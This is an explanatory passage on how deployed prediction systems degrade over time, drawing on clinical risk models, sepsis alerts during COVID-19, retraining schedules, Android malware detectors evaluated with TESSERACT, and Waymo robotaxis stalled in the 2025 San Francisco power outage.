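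The correction also works only for conditions that appeared often enough in the trial. Maguro's developers tried something similar for video by sampling Puffer's recordings to correct their imbalance, but Maguro still stalled almost four times as much as Fugu in ABR-Arena. Puffer's recordings may have contained too few connections like those of ABR-Arena's viewers. If so, no reweighting could have made up for the shortage.

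## Records of deployed models as conditions changed

Field trials usually end after weeks or months, but hospitals, app stores and taxi companies may rely on a system for years. Their records cover changes that nobody would arrange for an experiment, such as a pandemic or a citywide power cut. Some of the evidence below comes from systems in service, and the rest comes from researchers who froze a model and ran it on dated archives as if it had been in service. One advantage of the archives is that the model's predictions could not influence what happened to the patients.

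### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of some event, such as dying in hospital. Researchers judge it on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who will have the event above those who won't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called AUROC. Across all possible pairs of one patient who had the event and one who didn't, it is the proportion in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 patients given a 10% risk will have the event.

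A model can still rank patients correctly after its risk estimates have become inaccurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 4% risk for half of a hospital's patients and a 12% risk for the other half, and doctors treat everyone above 10%. Better nursing then halves every patient's risk. The ranking is still right, so the c-statistic barely changes, but the model still predicts 12% for the second group, and doctors keep treating them although their real risk is now 6%.

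In the best-known long-term comparison, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to United States veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven are learned systems, but they differ in flexibility. A regression model adds up weighted factors such as age, a random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and a neural network can fit still more complicated patterns.

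Every model maintained its discrimination, with c-statistics of around 0.75. Calibration got worse as every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the rate of kidney injury in these hospitals fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have been about a quarter too high by the end. The real overestimates may have been larger or smaller, because the patients also got older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

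Davis and colleagues found that the falling rate was strongly linked to the growing overestimates. The models began to differ when the relationship between the predictors and kidney injury changed. This suggests that the flexible models had captured something more lasting, but other results make it hard to generalise. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis on the same hospital system, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, for which a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

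*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression instead stayed better calibrated than models built from decision trees. The study measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimates are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In later periods, the slope stayed near 1 for logistic regression but was 0.88–0.93 for the tree-based models. Nobody can yet predict which kind of clinical model will hold up better over time.

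### Risks that fall while predictions rise

Changes in medical care can produce much larger errors than those in the kidney study. The EuroSCORE model estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
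| Average risk according to EuroSCORE | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Estimate divided by actual rate | 1.4 | 2.7 |

EuroSCORE's estimates of the death rate rose because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell anyway, probably because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved. These improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. EuroSCORE's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so checking discrimination alone would not have revealed the problem. By the end, a hospital with a death rate of 5.6%, twice the average, would still have been below EuroSCORE's average estimate.

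A model in service can also cause its own apparent drift. Suppose it correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 20% risk of some event, and doctors give them a treatment that prevents half of the expected events. Only 10 patients have the event instead of 20, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records, it will predict a lower risk for such patients, and doctors may then stop treating them. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

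A change of equipment can also make a model less accurate. Researchers trained a neural network to find hip fractures in X-ray images, and it reached a c-statistic of 0.78. When they compared only patients similar in age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the figure dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request, it dropped to 0.52, hardly better than chance. The network had apparently learned a lot about which patients doctors send to which scanner. A hospital that bought a new scanner could therefore lose much of the network's performance even if its patients stayed the same.

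### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial model, was in service when the COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. It scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and can alert staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan turned off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported too many alerts.

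Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert counts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They applied one alert threshold to all 24 hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
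| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The rise from 9% to 21% overstates the change in workload. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. Even if the number of patients triggering alerts had stayed at 953, the proportion would have risen to 14%, because only 6,634 patients remained. Staff still had to deal with 410 more alerts a day, an increase of 43%, during an emergency. Two weeks later the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day.

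The count doesn't show that the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues didn't test that. Many of the new patients were in danger. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But even a correct alert can be of little use. Many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, and it may not suit a viral disease. Staff who receive too many alerts may also start to ignore them.

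The episode is also poor evidence against learned models in particular. Older warning systems use simple clinical rules that count signs such as fever and rapid breathing. COVID-19 causes both, so those rules might have produced a similar surge in alerts, but Wong and colleagues counted only the Epic model's alerts.

### When to update a clinical model

Michigan responded by switching the alerts off. A less drastic response is to update the model. The simplest update is recalibration, which corrects the level of the estimates without changing their ranking. In the earlier example, halving every estimate would have been enough. Retraining refits the whole model and can also correct the ranking, but it needs more data and can introduce new errors.

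Recent simulations compare fixed retraining schedules. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) replays several years of children's visits to an emergency department. The model predicts which children will need a hospital bed, so one score is the error in the predicted number of beds needed per day.

| | AUROC, 2019 | AUROC, 2024 | Bed error, 2019 | Bed error, 2024 |
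|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Retrained every week | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Most of the unchanged model's decline in performance came after the start of 2022, when it began to underestimate admissions among the children it rated as high-risk. Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. Monthly retraining did almost as well, with an average bed error of 2.73, compared with 2.57 for weekly retraining, and the difference was not statistically significant. Retraining less often than monthly was significantly worse than retraining weekly.

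*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a similar test on emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. The unchanged model's AUROC was higher in those years (0.875) than in its training data (0.860), but its average bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, another case of good ranking with poor calibration. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further improvement. The unchanged model did worst between 2020 and 2022. A fixed schedule is poorly suited to that kind of change, because a hospital that retrained in January 2020 would have had to wait for its next scheduled retraining while the pandemic began.

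The alternative is to monitor the model and update it only when its calibration slips. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) present a detector for this in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*. A later study by Davis's group, summarised in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), followed a kidney-injury model for heart patients over six years. Monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, which produced better calibration than leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

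*High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review of systems that help pathologists, cites a test of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, in which 91% got worse with age. It warns against treating this result as a forecast for medical products. The review recommends finding the cause of a shift before retraining. If a laboratory has changed its staining method by mistake, for example, the right response is to correct the staining. It also advises hospitals to set thresholds in advance for suspending a model and to keep the previous version ready.

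### Malware written to escape detection

People who write malicious software, or malware, try to fool detectors, whereas patients don't change in order to fool a prediction model. Malware writers can often run a detector on their own program and alter the program until it passes. In this respect they resemble the adversary that beat KataGo. Harmless programs also change as developers adopt new operating system functions.

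Traditional malware detectors use a list of hand-written signatures. An analyst takes a malicious program apart and picks out a pattern that identifies it, such as a sequence of bytes. The detector then searches every new program for that pattern. Signatures rarely raise false alarms, and an analyst can explain each match. But someone has to find the malware before an analyst can write its signature, and the malware's author can often evade detection by changing a few bytes. Like R1's rules, a signature list depends on people who keep adding to it.

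A learned detector instead looks for features that malicious programs tend to share. One for Android phones might record which permissions an app requests and which system functions it uses, then learn from thousands of labelled apps which combinations are suspicious. It can recognise a variant no analyst has seen if the variant resembles earlier malware.

By the late 2010s, researchers had published detectors with near-perfect scores. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that much of this success came from the tests. They usually reported the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malware that the detector finds:

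F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose there are 100 malicious apps, and a detector raises 80 alarms, 60 of them correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.67.

The usual test of a malware detector mixed apps from several years, then divided them at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training set almost always contained relatives of the malware in the test set, including some that appeared later. A detector in real use cannot be trained on future malware, so Pendlebury and colleagues require every training app to be older than every test app.

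They add two more rules. Malicious and harmless apps have to come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The test also needs a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android. For example, a hypothetical detector finds 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and five false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89. One of the published results had used 86% malware.

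### Measuring the decay

To summarise how a detector ages, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). They calculate the score f for each of N successive periods, average each pair of neighbouring scores, and then average the results:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

If F1 is 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.5, the two consecutive pairs average 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. A detector that stays at 0.7 and one that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 have the same AUT. The AUT is useful for choosing a detector to leave in place for the whole period, but it can't show when that detector stopped being good enough.

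The researchers trained three detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, using 129,728 apps in all. DREBIN weighs features such as permissions. MaMaDroid feeds the pattern of calls between functions into a random forest. The third detector is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. In the table, the first column of scores gives the F1 after a random split, and the others give the AUT over 24 months.

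| Detector | Random split | Trained once, on 2014 | Monthly retraining, 1% of new apps | Monthly retraining, all new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | – | 0.64 | – | – |

Without retraining, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Its average precision was still 0.75, but its average recall was only 0.48. A company that judged it by complaints about false alarms could easily have thought it was working well.

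The neural network did best over the two years, although DREBIN beat it in the first few months. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that DREBIN relies heavily on a few features that soon go out of date, but they don't claim that neural networks always age better. Age explains only part of MaMaDroid's poor performance, since raising the share of malware in its training data from 10% to 50%, without adding newer apps, increased its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53.

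Retraining helped a lot, but it required people to label the new apps first. Retraining on every app took 71,988 labels over the two years. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the labelling would take 900 days, longer than the test period. Labelling only the 1% of apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence took 709 labels, or about nine days of work, and brought more than half of the improvement from full retraining. With 10% of the apps labelled, DREBIN reached 0.80, close to the result of full retraining. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that detectors may perform unevenly over time even when developers retrain them.

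By contrast, Fugu, the video-streaming algorithm, gained nothing measurable from daily retraining, probably because home Internet connections don't adapt to an algorithm. However, the malware archive doesn't separate decay caused by deliberate evasion from decay caused by ordinary changes in apps. The apps are also about ten years old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current detectors.

The test also can't rank learned detectors against signatures, because its labels came from commercial antivirus products. The researchers labeled an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the rest. Malware that every product missed therefore counted as harmless, which makes the older products look perfect by definition. The labels also come from long after the apps appeared, because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A fair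 comparison would need the verdict each product gave on the day an app was released.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), which also describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Unlike failures in the simulated driving benchmarks, these stoppages blocked real traffic.

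Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars are designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. They crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

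This can happen even when every car behaves as usual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car asks for confirmation at one unlit signal in five, and the support team can answer two requests a minute. In a small power cut, cars arrive at unlit signals twice a minute, so the team gets a request every two and a half minutes and answers it immediately. In a large one, cars arrive 15 times a minute and send three requests, so the backlog grows by one request a minute. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. A test of one car at one unlit signal would not have revealed the problem.

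Some robotaxis also blocked others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote support that treats each car separately is badly suited to this situation.

By Waymo's account, the failure came mainly from a written procedure and the capacity of remote support. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It was changing them to suit its larger fleet. The role of the learned driving is unknown, because Waymo doesn't say which parts of its system are learned or why a car requests confirmation at one signal and not at another. If low confidence in a learned component's output triggered the requests, that component contributed too. Waymo also doesn't say how many cars stalled or how many requests they sent, so a success rate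 can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings. The independent reports confirm that cars stopped in traffic, but the explanation comes only from Waymo.

Waymo stopped the service during the power cut, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening. Within three days of the failure, Waymo announced a software update that alerts cars to power cuts in their area, so that they can cross unlit signals more decisively without having to infer a wider power cut from a single signal.

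The update deals with one known cause. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to require proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might cut power, block roads and interrupt the mobile network at the same time, and a car that needs confirmation can't get it without a connection.

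### Missing comparisons

None of these records involves random assignment. When COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals, their patients, staffing and treatments changed within a few weeks, and no similar group of hospitals was unaffected by the pandemic. Wong and colleagues could therefore measure how the alerts changed but not how much each cause contributed.

Updates also make it hard to tell why a system's results changed. If Waymo's cars do better in the next large power cut, the cause may be the new software, a larger support team or a different pattern of traffic. A company may also change a system without announcing it, so that a record covering several years combines results from several systems under one name. Researchers avoid this by freezing a model and running it on an archive, as Davis and Pendlebury did, but they then can't learn how people would have responded to its output.

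Long records probably favour successful systems as well, because a hospital that abandons a poor model usually stops collecting results for it.

Deployment records are least useful for comparing learned and hand-engineered systems, because an organisation that installs a learned system normally switches off the old one. A hospital could instead keep its old sepsis rules scoring every patient in the background, without showing staff the results. After the next sudden change, it could count how many alerts each system would have produced for the same patients and how many of those patients had sepsis. This would cost little, though the alerts that staff did see would still affect how some patients fared. To find out which system leads to better care, the hospital would have to assign wards to one or the other at random.
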